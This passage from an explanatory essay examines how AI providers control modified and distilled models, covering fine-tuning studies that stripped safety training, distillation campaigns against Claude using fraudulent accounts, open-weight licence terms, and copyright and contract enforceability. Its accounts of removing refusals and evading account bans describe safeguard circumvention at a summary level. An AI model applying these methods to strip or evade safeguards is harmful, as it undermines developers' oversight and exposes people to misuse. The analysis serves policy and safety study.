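Screening customers' training data gives a provider less reliable control than storing the modified models itself. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 in fees were enough to remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's own service. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei et al., 2024) described training data disguised so that each example looked harmless. GPT-4 trained on this data followed harmful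 instructions 99% of the time. Both experiments used models that are now old. In both cases, though, OpenAI still held the modified model and could have deleted it as soon as it discovered the problem.

### Distillation

A competitor can distil a hosted model by training on its answers, even though the provider keeps the weights. Facebook could stop supplying friends' data and still have a useful API, but an AI company can't withhold its model's answers, because those are what customers pay for. Leading developers' terms forbid customers from using the answers to train competing models, a rule similar to Twitter's ban on substitute apps.

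In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to conduct another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported.

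Anthropic's September report gave larger figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

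The Alibaba figure covers some of the same period as the one from June, so the two shouldn't be added together. Not every exchange was a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. Anthropic also says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

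If the figures are right, rate limits and bans did little to stop the largest campaign. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, which might not look unusual for an automated coding tool. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Some labs didn't need accounts. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Those people were in a similar position to the Facebook friends whose data Kogan collected.

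In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a similar allegation, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically extracting capabilities from US models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies considered distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

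None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, which a Chinese embassy spokesman called a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's commerce ministry had already replied in July to earlier accusations, saying that they had no evidence or legal basis and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September it added that distillation was a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

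In July the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make its new Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 two weeks later (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia didn't mention that Fable had also been available before the shutdown on 12 June. But other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*), and Anthropic's own September report gives the Fable claim little support, because it says Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, a less powerful line of models.

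The charge of double standards has some merit. American companies distil models too, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. However, Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method and objects to fake identities, stolen payment details and breaches of its terms, which the ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address. The evidence for these allegations is mostly in Anthropic's private logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The US advisory makes the general pattern more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on data from American AI companies. There is much more uncertainty about how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models than about whether it happened.

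Banning an account doesn't recover the transcripts or change a model already trained on them. Anthropic adds that such a model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. But a lab that depends on distillation has to return whenever the provider's model improves, which gives the provider another chance to stop it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Kratsios has argued that companies relying on distillation may fall behind as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

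Anthropic now looks for networks of linked accounts, requires proof of identity from customers it suspects, and shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. The US agencies also suggested secretly giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know. Stronger safeguards seem to have had some effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

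## What do open-weight licences say about modified models?

Developers that publish a model's weights can't check each use against their rules, as a company can with requests to its API, so they put their conditions in a licence and rely on people to follow them. Some write their own detailed licences, which read much like a game's EULA. Others use a short, standard open-source software licence that requires little more than a copyright notice.

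Two of the best-known detailed licences are Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covers Gemma models before Gemma 4. Developers who don't want to write their own can adopt a RAIL, or Responsible AI License, a template that combines broad permission with a list of forbidden uses. The usual example is CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The chip maker NVIDIA wrote a licence with an unusual clause about removing safeguards. MIT and Apache 2.0 are the most common short open-source licences, and Moonshot AI added conditions to the MIT License for its Kimi models.

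The table compares the terms that matter most for modified models. The NVIDIA column describes the company's October 2025 licence, which it has since dropped for most of its new models.

| | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 | RAIL | NVIDIA, October 2025 | Kimi K3 | MIT and Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled models count as derivatives | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
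| Use restrictions | Separate policy | Separate policy | List in the licence | Ethics terms; no weakening of guardrails | Obey the law | None |
| What the next user must receive | Copy of the licence | Copy, plus binding use restrictions | Copy, plus binding use restrictions | Copy with the original model | Copy of the licence | Copy of the licence |
| Naming and credit | "Built with Llama"; model names start with "Llama" | Notice file; marks on changed files | Marks on changed files | Notice file; extra credit for Cosmos models | "Kimi K3" shown in large products | Existing notices; Apache also needs marks on changed files |
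| Size thresholds | 700 million monthly users | None | None | None | Revenue and user thresholds | None |
| Termination for breach | Yes, with deletion | Yes, with deletion | No general clause | Automatic for weakening guardrails | No clause | No general clause |
| Right to restrict use remotely | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

### Which models count as derivatives

Google's definition of a Gemma derivative is one of the broadest. It covers modifications, "works based on Gemma", and any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. A model distilled from Gemma 3's answers is therefore a derivative, but the answers are not, and Google claims no rights in them. BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, a RAIL for models that write code, also covers distillation. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, an online discussion among licensing specialists, one contributor criticised such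 definitions because somebody who distils a model through an API may never have received the weights or seen the licence.

Meta uses a naming rule instead of defining a derivative. Anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and shares it must start the model's name with "Llama". TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that Llama's licence bans training competing models, but the Llama 4 licence has no such ban.

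Open-source licences are even vaguer, because they were written for programs. In *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that these licences don't define basic machine-learning activities. Their example is the GNU General Public License, which also covers Electronic Arts' Command & Conquer code. They say somebody could modify a model under this licence and keep the result closed without breaking any term, despite the licence's pass-down clause.

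### Limits on use and limits on modification

Most of the detailed licences restrict how people use a model but not how they change its weights. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids impersonating people, presenting the model's outputs as human, or hiding a system's known dangers from its users. Under Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which also covers derivatives, nobody may "allow others" to use them for a forbidden purpose. Google reserves the right to update this policy, so the rules for a model can change after people have downloaded it.

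Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared five such policies in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. All five restrict harmful uses, illegal uses and deception. Gemma's policy also restricts sexually explicit content, DeepSeek's restricts military use, and Stable Diffusion's RAIL restricts medical and legal uses. Anyone who merged models from several developers would have to obey all of their restrictions.

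NVIDIA's October 2025 licence also restricts modification. People who bypass, disable or weaken a "guardrail" in the model automatically lose their rights unless they replace it with a substantially similar one that suits their use. An earlier NVIDIA licence had no such exception, so a company could have lost its rights by replacing NVIDIA's filter with a stricter one. The newer clause still doesn't make clear whether a guardrail includes a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests or only separate filters and settings. It also doesn't cover somebody who later downloads the stripped model, because that person hasn't bypassed the guardrail.

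The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences do not restrict how a model is used, but some developers publish a separate usage policy alongside the licence, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Alibaba does the same for its Qwen models, although neither the licence nor Qwen's documentation on Hugging Face mentions the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights does not allow for such limits, which would make the policies little more than requests.

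### What people must pass on

Google's terms and the RAILs contain true pass-down clauses. Suppose Ana fine-tunes Gemma 3 and shares the result with Ben, who modifies it again and gives it to Chloe. Ana must include Google's use restrictions in her agreement with Ben as "an enforceable provision", and Ben must do the same for Chloe. Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, notes in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that the same wording in a RAIL obliges people to make the restrictions enforceable, but not to enforce them. The wording also leaves unclear who could enforce them. Ana might be the only person with a contract that holds Ben to the restrictions, and she has little reason to sue him.

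Meta relies less on this chain. Under its licence, anyone who uses any part of Llama accepts Meta's terms directly, and anyone who shares a modified version must include a copy of the licence. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence is looser because people who modify a model may put different terms on their own versions.

Google and BigCode also count hosting as distribution. A company that lets the public use a modified Gemma through a website therefore has most of the same duties as one that shares the file. MIT and Apache 2.0 require notices only when somebody passes on a copy, so a company that keeps the model on its own servers doesn't have to mention it.

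Meta spells out its credit condition most carefully. A product that contains Llama must display "Built with Llama", though a line on an "about" page or in the documentation is enough. These rules advertise Meta's work and make modified models easier to trace. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests that Moonshot had a similar motive for its own display rule, because American companies were adopting cheap Chinese models without disclosing it.

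### Special rules for large companies

Meta's Llama 4 licence excludes companies that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release, unless Meta grants them a separate licence. The test applies only at release, so a start-up that later reaches a billion users keeps its rights. In practice, the clause targets a few companies that were already Meta's rivals.

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, added one paragraph to the standard MIT text. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

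A year later, Moonshot AI kept this rule for Kimi K3 and added a stricter one for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot exempts internal use and any use of K3 through its own products or certified partners. The programmer Simon Willison noted on release day that seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026). Some had presumably reached agreements beforehand.

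Moonshot's rule has the same commercial purpose as Twitter's ban on substitute apps. It protects Moonshot's API from competitors that could run the same model more cheaply, and it does not affect whether a modified K3 is safe.

### Ending permission

Meta and Google can both terminate the licence of anyone who breaks its terms. After termination, a Llama user must delete "the Llama Materials", while a Gemma user must delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. Google's wording is clearer about modified versions, and its broad definition of derivatives includes distilled models that the user trained. NVIDIA and Meta also end the licence of people who bring certain intellectual property lawsuits over the model.

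Google goes further and reserves the right to restrict use that breaches its terms "remotely or otherwise". BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, has a similar clause in its RAIL. A developer could restrict use of a model on its own servers, but neither Google nor BigScience describes a way to disable a copy on somebody else's computer. BigScience accepts that its restrictions may not prevent misuse of openly released models, but it expects the possibility of enforcement to deter some people.

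Google's original 2024 terms also required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". Willison (2024) disliked this because one of the main benefits of running your own model is that nobody can update it and break prompts you have carefully tested. Rockstar has the same kind of rule for FiveM and can keep outdated servers off its official list, but Google had no way to check which version people were running. The current terms say only that Google may update Gemma.

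### The move to permissive licences

Chae and colleagues examined the licences of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They classed 307 of the models (61.4%) as having permissive licences, which let people use, change and share a model for almost any purpose. Of these, 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT. Only 21.2% of the 500 had a usage policy mentioned in their documentation, and 15% had no explicit licence.

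The figure includes ten models under an "Nvidia-open" licence, which may have had the guardrail clause. Without those ten, the share is 59.4%. Qwen alone accounts for 96 of the 500 models, so the result depends heavily on one company's choice of licence. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found a more even split in May 2026, according to TechTarget. Of 40 models that weren't closed, half qualified as "open weights" under a classification from the G7 countries and half fell into the more restricted "weights available" category.

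A single count also can't show whether licences are becoming more permissive. Better evidence is that several large developers have dropped conditions they used to impose. DeepSeek's early releases had a custom licence with use restrictions, but its more recent ones use the MIT licence. On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, dropping the pass-down clause, the right to restrict use remotely and the claim over distilled models in its earlier terms. Those terms still apply to the older Gemma models.

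NVIDIA added the exception to its guardrail clause in 2025. In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published a new agreement, modelled on Apache 2.0, that grants irrevocable rights and has no guardrail clause. On 28 May 2026, it adopted OpenMDW-1.1, a licence from the Linux Foundation (2026), for future releases in four of its model families. NVIDIA lists the Nemotron 3 language models and Cosmos 3 video models under OpenMDW, but still lists the Isaac GR00T robotics family under the older licence and Apache 2.0.

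OpenMDW is a permissive licence for everything in a model release, including weights, data, code and documentation. Users must keep the licence text and any notices when they pass the material on. They lose their rights if they sue over patents or copyright in it, except in response to a similar lawsuit against them. The licence places no restrictions on outputs, so anyone may use them for distillation. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the project's own blog, counted 48 groups of releases under the licence by the end of August 2026. Thirty of them were from NVIDIA, so the licence isn't yet an industry standard.

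### Why developers give up their conditions

Custom licences deter the businesses that model developers want as users. A company's lawyers already know Apache 2.0, but they have to read each custom licence, work out what its use restrictions mean and watch for changes. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that restrictive and unclear drafting creates a legal risk that open-source licences avoid. Google gave much the same reason in *Gemma 4* (2026), promising developers they would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The Linux Foundation's Michael Dolan thinks NVIDIA also wanted to stop answering users' questions about its licence.

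Developers may not lose much by leaving restrictions out of their licences, since they can't detect most breaches and a court might not enforce the terms anyway. NVIDIA also profits from selling the chips that run models, so it benefits when more people use its models, whatever changes they make. The EU's AI Act gives developers another incentive by exempting models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

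A developer that wants to call its licence open source has to give up all use restrictions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves such licences, judges them against the Open Source Definition. The fifth criterion forbids discrimination against persons or groups, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's exclusion of its largest rivals. The sixth forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so a licence that bans military use fails it. When Dolan asked the OSI to approve OpenMDW-1.1 in August, in *For Approval* (2026), he had to affirm that the licence met both criteria.

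The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) states the principle behind these criteria, which is that people should be able to use, study, modify and share software without asking anyone's permission. The criteria also have a practical reason, because a large program may contain hundreds of components by different authors. If each author could forbid a few uses, nobody could easily tell which uses of the whole program were allowed.

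Critics answer that a rule designed for software doesn't suit models that can help with serious crimes. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 with a usage policy attached and explicit terms on outputs and distillation. This would remove the contradiction between a permissive licence and a separate policy. But the new licence would not be open source, and companies trust Apache 2.0 mainly because it is, so developers who have just given up custom terms seem unlikely to adopt it.

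Moonshot, by contrast, has added conditions, but they concern credit and revenue. In the licences compared here, developers are dropping conditions meant to prevent harm faster than those that protect their business. Game companies similarly put protecting their business ahead of preventing harm.

### Three invented examples

A small clinic fine-tunes a model to turn doctors' dictation into medical notes and runs it on its own computer. MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW clearly allow this. Because the clinic never shares the model, it doesn't have to credit anyone. It also doesn't have to pass on Gemma's restrictions or give the model a Llama name. Kimi K3's conditions don't affect a business this small.

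Some other terms restrict who can use a model or what they can use it for. Meta doesn't license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the EU, so a clinic in Lyon couldn't use them. RAIL's restriction on medical uses is aimed at giving medical advice and interpreting results. It probably allows a model that only tidies up dictation, but probably rules out one that suggests a diagnosis. Some health models have separate terms, such as Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which also count distilled models as derivatives.

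NVIDIA's guardrail clause is a less obvious risk. Chae and colleagues warn that a model's safety properties may not survive fine-tuning. If the clinic's training made the model slightly worse at refusing harmful requests, and those refusals count as a guardrail, the clinic could lose its licence automatically without knowing that anything had changed.

A company might fine-tune a model, run it on its own servers and sell access under its own brand without naming the base model, telling customers that it built the assistant itself. If the base model is Llama, this breaks the licence's requirement to display "Built with Llama". If it is Gemma 3, the company has to include Google's use restrictions in its own terms and tell customers that they apply, which would reveal the base model. A RAIL that treats hosting as distribution, such as BigCode's, has the same effect.

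With Kimi K2, the company can hide the base model until the assistant has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The same thresholds apply to K3, unless the company uses the model through Moonshot or a certified partner. K3's extra rule for model-hosting companies might not apply, because the licence exempts finished products that confine the model to particular features. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence requires public credit for hosted products only if they use a Cosmos model. MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW let the company hide the base model as long as it stays on the company's servers. If the company put the model inside a phone app, it would have to include the licence's notices, though few customers would read them. Lying about who made the model wouldn't break the licence, though it might break consumer law.

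Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals and uploads the result to a model hub from a throwaway account. If they leave out the licence text, they break most of these licences, including MIT, but they can easily fix that by adding it. They can also include every other notice, mark the changed files and, for a Llama model, start the name with "Llama".

The upload now complies with MIT, Apache 2.0, OpenMDW and Kimi K3's licence. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence is the only one in the table that directly forbids removing refusals, provided that trained refusals count as guardrails. It is unclear whether the upload complies with the Llama, Gemma and RAIL licences, because they list forbidden harmful uses and removing refusals isn't itself one of them. Google could argue that the uploader has "allowed" other people to misuse Gemma, but that is partly true of anyone who shares a capable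 model. Anyone who later uses the model for fraud would certainly break the terms. None of the licences requires the uploader to give a name or notify the developer, so Google might not know whom to accuse.

| | Clinic's private model | Hosted product that hides its base model | Anonymous upload with all notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Allowed, with an EU exception | Breach | Unclear |
| Gemma before version 4 | Allowed | Breach | Unclear |
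| RAIL | Depends on the medical task | Breach if hosting counts as distribution | Unclear |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Allowed if guardrails still work | Allowed, except for Cosmos | Probably a breach |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed | Allowed below the thresholds | Allowed |
| MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The licences therefore do more about the dishonest company than about the dangerous upload. The clinic is the least likely of the three to hurt anyone, but it has to worry about an EU exclusion, a medical restriction and accidentally breaching the guardrail clause.

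### The licences and the five controls

Game companies limit what modders may change, whereas most model developers limit only how people use the modified model. NVIDIA's guardrail clause did limit modification, but NVIDIA has dropped it from its newer licences.

**Dependence.** No licence can make a downloaded model need its developer's servers. Moonshot's licence for K3 comes closest to creating this kind of dependence, because it requires large hosting companies to have an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model. The requirement affects a few easily identified businesses, and most other users can ignore it.

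The licences' most detailed terms are about distribution, covering copies, notices, names and terms that must be passed on to recipients. They set conditions on sharing, but none of the developers reserves distribution for itself. Under all the licences in the table, people may share a modified model on any website, and most may sell it, which CD Projekt Red and Rockstar don't freely allow for mods.

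Meta, Google and NVIDIA reserved the right to end permission to use their models, and Google also reserved the right to restrict use remotely. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 gives up most of this power, because the copyright licence is irrevocable. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, so it has less legal power to withdraw that model than Gemma 3, although it has no practical way to recall either.

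**Selection.** AI developers have claimed far fewer rights over modified versions than game companies have. Meta and NVIDIA both state that people own the modified versions they make, whereas Blizzard's policy for Warcraft III gives Blizzard ownership of mods. Amazon Games and CD Projekt Red at least take a licence to their players' mods, but Meta, Google and Moonshot don't ask for one to modified models. Meta would therefore need permission to use somebody's improved Llama in its next release, unless that person had already published it under a permissive licence.

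## Would a court enforce those terms?

Game companies seldom sue modders, but they usually have a strong case when they do, because copyright protects most of what a game contains, including the art, story, code and music that people created. Only the copyright owner may copy this material or allow others to base new works on it. US law calls these new works derivative works, and gives translations, film versions and abridgements as examples. A EULA adds contract terms to these rights, but a studio could stop many unauthorised mods without one.

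### Duke Nukem and the Game Genie

In two cases from the 1990s, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered how far these rights extend. The first concerned the Game Genie, a device that players inserted between a Nintendo cartridge and the console. It replaced individual values that the cartridge sent to the console, which could give a character extra lives or let it float over obstacles, without changing the cartridge itself.

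Nintendo argued that the altered game on the screen was an unauthorised derivative work. Judge Farris (1992) disagreed in *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.*, because a derivative work must incorporate the original in some "concrete or permanent form" and the device's effects were temporary. He compared the device to a kaleidoscope, which doesn't create an unlawful work when somebody points it at a painting. He added that even if players were making derivative works, changing a game for fun at home was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission.

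The second case concerned Duke Nukem 3D, a shooting game that came with 29 levels and an editor for making more. Players shared their own levels free online, with the publisher's encouragement. A company called Micro Star downloaded 300 of them and sold them on a CD. Each level file contained instructions for which image to put where, but none of the game's art, so Micro Star argued that it had copied nothing.

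In *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc.* (1998), Judge Kozinski rejected this argument. A level file describes the screen in exact detail, as sheet music describes a melody, so the new levels did have a permanent form. The levels were also new stories about Duke Nukem, and only the copyright owner may make sequels. The court ordered a preliminary injunction that stopped sales until trial.

Micro Star couldn't rely on the licence either. FormGen, the publisher, had told players that they must offer their levels free, and the two companies disagreed over whether this term was binding. Kozinski said it made no difference, because the licence prohibited selling the levels if it was valid, and Micro Star had no written permission if it wasn't. A copyright owner can therefore win even when its licence is badly drafted, because the other side needs the licence to make its copying lawful.

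An adapter for an AI model resembles a Duke Nukem level file because it contains none of the original weights and is useless without them. But the level files infringed because they continued a story that copyright protected. Kozinski noted that they would not infringe if another game could use them to tell an unrelated story. An adapter continues no story, so the comparison helps an AI developer only if copyright protects the original weights.

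The law is less settled for mods that replace nearly everything in a game. In *Man, Mod, and Law*, Rosen argues that some of these "total conversions" are independent works, while a critic he cites thinks they remain derivative because they use the game's engine. Courts have had little chance to decide, since most lawsuits have been about cheating, piracy and compatibility. Rosen still thinks a game licence's ban on mods is probably enforceable. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), for example, an appeals court enforced Blizzard's licence against programmers who had built a substitute for its online service.

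### Conditions and promises

Breaking a licence doesn't always infringe copyright. Some terms are conditions, which limit the permission the licence gives, so anyone who copies the work in breach of them does so without permission. Others are only promises, which lawyers call covenants, and breaking one is a breach of contract.

Blizzard lost a large part of a case because of this distinction. MDY Industries sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of World of Warcraft while its user was away. By September 2008 it had sold 120,000 licences and brought in $3.5 million. Blizzard's terms prohibited such programs, and Blizzard argued that Glider users infringed its copyright, because a computer copies the game into memory whenever the game runs and the users' permission to make that copy didn't cover cheating.

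Judge Callahan (2010), in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, held that the ban was only a promise. A breach infringes copyright if it goes beyond the licence in a way that involves an act reserved to the copyright owner, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. She borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which a licence lets somebody make one copy of a book but forbids reading the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but making one copy and reading to the end would only break a contract, because copyright doesn't cover reading. She warned that Blizzard's theory would let any software company turn conduct it disliked into copyright infringement.

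Open-source developers had won a more favourable ruling two years earlier in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Jacobsen had released model-railway software under the Artistic License, which let people copy, modify and share it if they met certain conditions. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2008), Katzer used some of the files without describing his changes or including the licence information. The trial court saw this as a breach of contract at most, partly because the licence was so broad.

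The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, set that decision aside. The licence granted its rights "provided that" users met the conditions, and the legal blog Filewrapper explains that those words create a condition under California contract law. Creative Commons welcomed the result in *THE "IP" Court Supports Enforceability of CC Licenses* (2008) because it let people who publish work under free licences seek court orders against infringers.

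A copyright claim can be worth far more money than a contract claim. Contract damages normally cover only the loss that the breach caused. *Video game modding in the U.S. intellectual property law* (2022) gives the example of *iRacing v. Robinson*, in which a court awarded one dollar against a man who had reverse engineered a racing game in breach of its licence. Copyright damages can include the infringer's profits or, instead, up to $150,000 per work without proof of actual loss. A court can also seize the copies, award legal costs and order the infringer to stop. And a copyright owner can sue people who never agreed to any terms, which matters a great deal for files that pass between strangers.

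If copyright does protect weights, Callahan's test would make some licence terms much easier to enforce through copyright than others. A requirement to include the licence with every copy is close to the terms in *Jacobsen*. A ban on using the model for fraud is more like the ban on reading the last ten pages. Somebody who uses a downloaded model to write scam emails has broken a promise, but writing a scam email isn't an act that copyright reserves to the owner. Most of the terms meant to prevent harm would therefore still depend on contract law.

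NVIDIA's former guardrail clause might have been an exception, because it made the licence depend on how people modified the model, and copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to modify a work.

Blizzard still won part of its case against MDY, Glider's maker, for a reason unrelated to its licence. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits selling tools that get round a technical barrier controlling access to a copyrighted work. Blizzard had built a program called Warden, which looked for bots and kept their users off its servers, and MDY had redesigned Glider to avoid detection. Callahan upheld MDY's liability under the DMCA's rule.

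### Does copyright protect weights?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), computer scientist Henderson and law professor Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't protect weights in most cases. Their first reason is that US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said that a person must have exercised creative control over a work and actually formed its expressive elements. Someone who prompts an image generator usually doesn't meet this test, because the prompt is like an instruction to a hired artist and the machine decides how to carry it out.

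Henderson and Lemley see training in much the same way. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process then sets billions of numbers, and nobody decides what any of them should be. Henderson and Lemley's second reason is that US copyright excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, however original, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

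The best counterargument is that copyright protects ordinary software even after another program has translated its source code into object code, the form a computer can run. Like a model's weights, object code is a long string of numbers that a machine produced and that few people can read. In most of the cases where courts refused to protect functional parts of a program, the defendant had copied only those parts and written the rest, whereas somebody who downloads a model copies the whole file.

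Henderson and Lemley reply that object code translates something a person wrote, whereas no human text corresponds to the weights. This is a good answer, but it may not settle the question, because developers can deliberately train a model to express a particular political viewpoint, and researchers can edit some specific behaviours. A judge might find enough human authorship in those decisions, especially if someone fine-tuned a small model on examples they wrote themselves.

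A developer could try other arguments, though each has a serious weakness.

- **The training data.** Copyright can protect a creative selection of material, even if somebody else owns each item. But the US Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), and gathering whatever is available online may be no more creative.
- **Memorised text.** A developer could write some text, train the model to memorise it and claim copyright in the copy inside the weights. This would help the authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their books.
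- **The software that runs the model.** Copyright probably protects this code, but users can usually run the same weights with different software.

EU copyright law raises a similar problem, because it protects a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation. Henderson and Lemley cite the legal scholar Begoña Gonzalez Otero, who reached a similar conclusion about machine-learning models under EU law. The EU also has a separate database right, with no US equivalent, that protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data and requires no creativity. But it covers only collections of independent items that people can look up one by one. A single weight means nothing without the others, so a developer would struggle to show that the right covers a model.

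In 2025, a Beijing court reportedly used unfair-competition law instead to protect a model's structure and parameters. Unlike a contract claim, this kind of claim can succeed against a rival that never accepted any terms. But it would probably be less useful for controlling modified open-weight models. Unfair-competition law mainly protects businesses from competitors, so it is better suited to a case against a company that copies a model into a rival product than one against a hobbyist who removes safeguards. A developer that invited everyone to download its weights would also find it harder to argue that the copying was unfair.

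### If only contract law remains

Two people can make a binding agreement about something that neither of them owns, so a licence might still work as a contract. The developer first has to show that the user agreed to it. US courts usually enforce terms that people must click to accept, but they are much less willing to enforce terms that a company merely posts on its website. Meta asks people to accept its licence before they download Llama from the official source. But other people have re-uploaded many copies, sometimes without the licence, and users can download those without clicking to accept any terms.

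A contract binds only the people who made it. If Ben posted Ana's modified Gemma 3 online without any terms and Chloe downloaded it, Google might have a claim against Ana or Ben but probably none against Chloe. A copyright owner could sue all three if they had copied the model without permission. Henderson and Lemley therefore think open-weight licences are harder to enforce than the terms of a hosted service. The developer encourages people to pass the model on, and without copyright the developer has little legal connection to those who receive it.

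Meta has already had trouble enforcing the terms of its websites. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge rejected its contract claim against a company that had collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data could see the posts without logging in, so Meta's terms didn't apply to that collection.

Even someone who clicked "I agree" may have a defence called preemption. In the United States, copyright law is federal and contract law is mostly state law, and federal law prevails when they conflict. The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and many courts apply this rule even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise, a company could use a contract to recreate a right that Congress had refused to grant.

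Appeals courts disagree about when a contract creates a right equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that the two rights aren't equivalent because a contract affects only the people who agree to it, while copyright applies to everyone. Many courts have followed this decision. The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022, when it rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley see almost the same situation in distillation, where a developer uses its terms to control text that it doesn't own.

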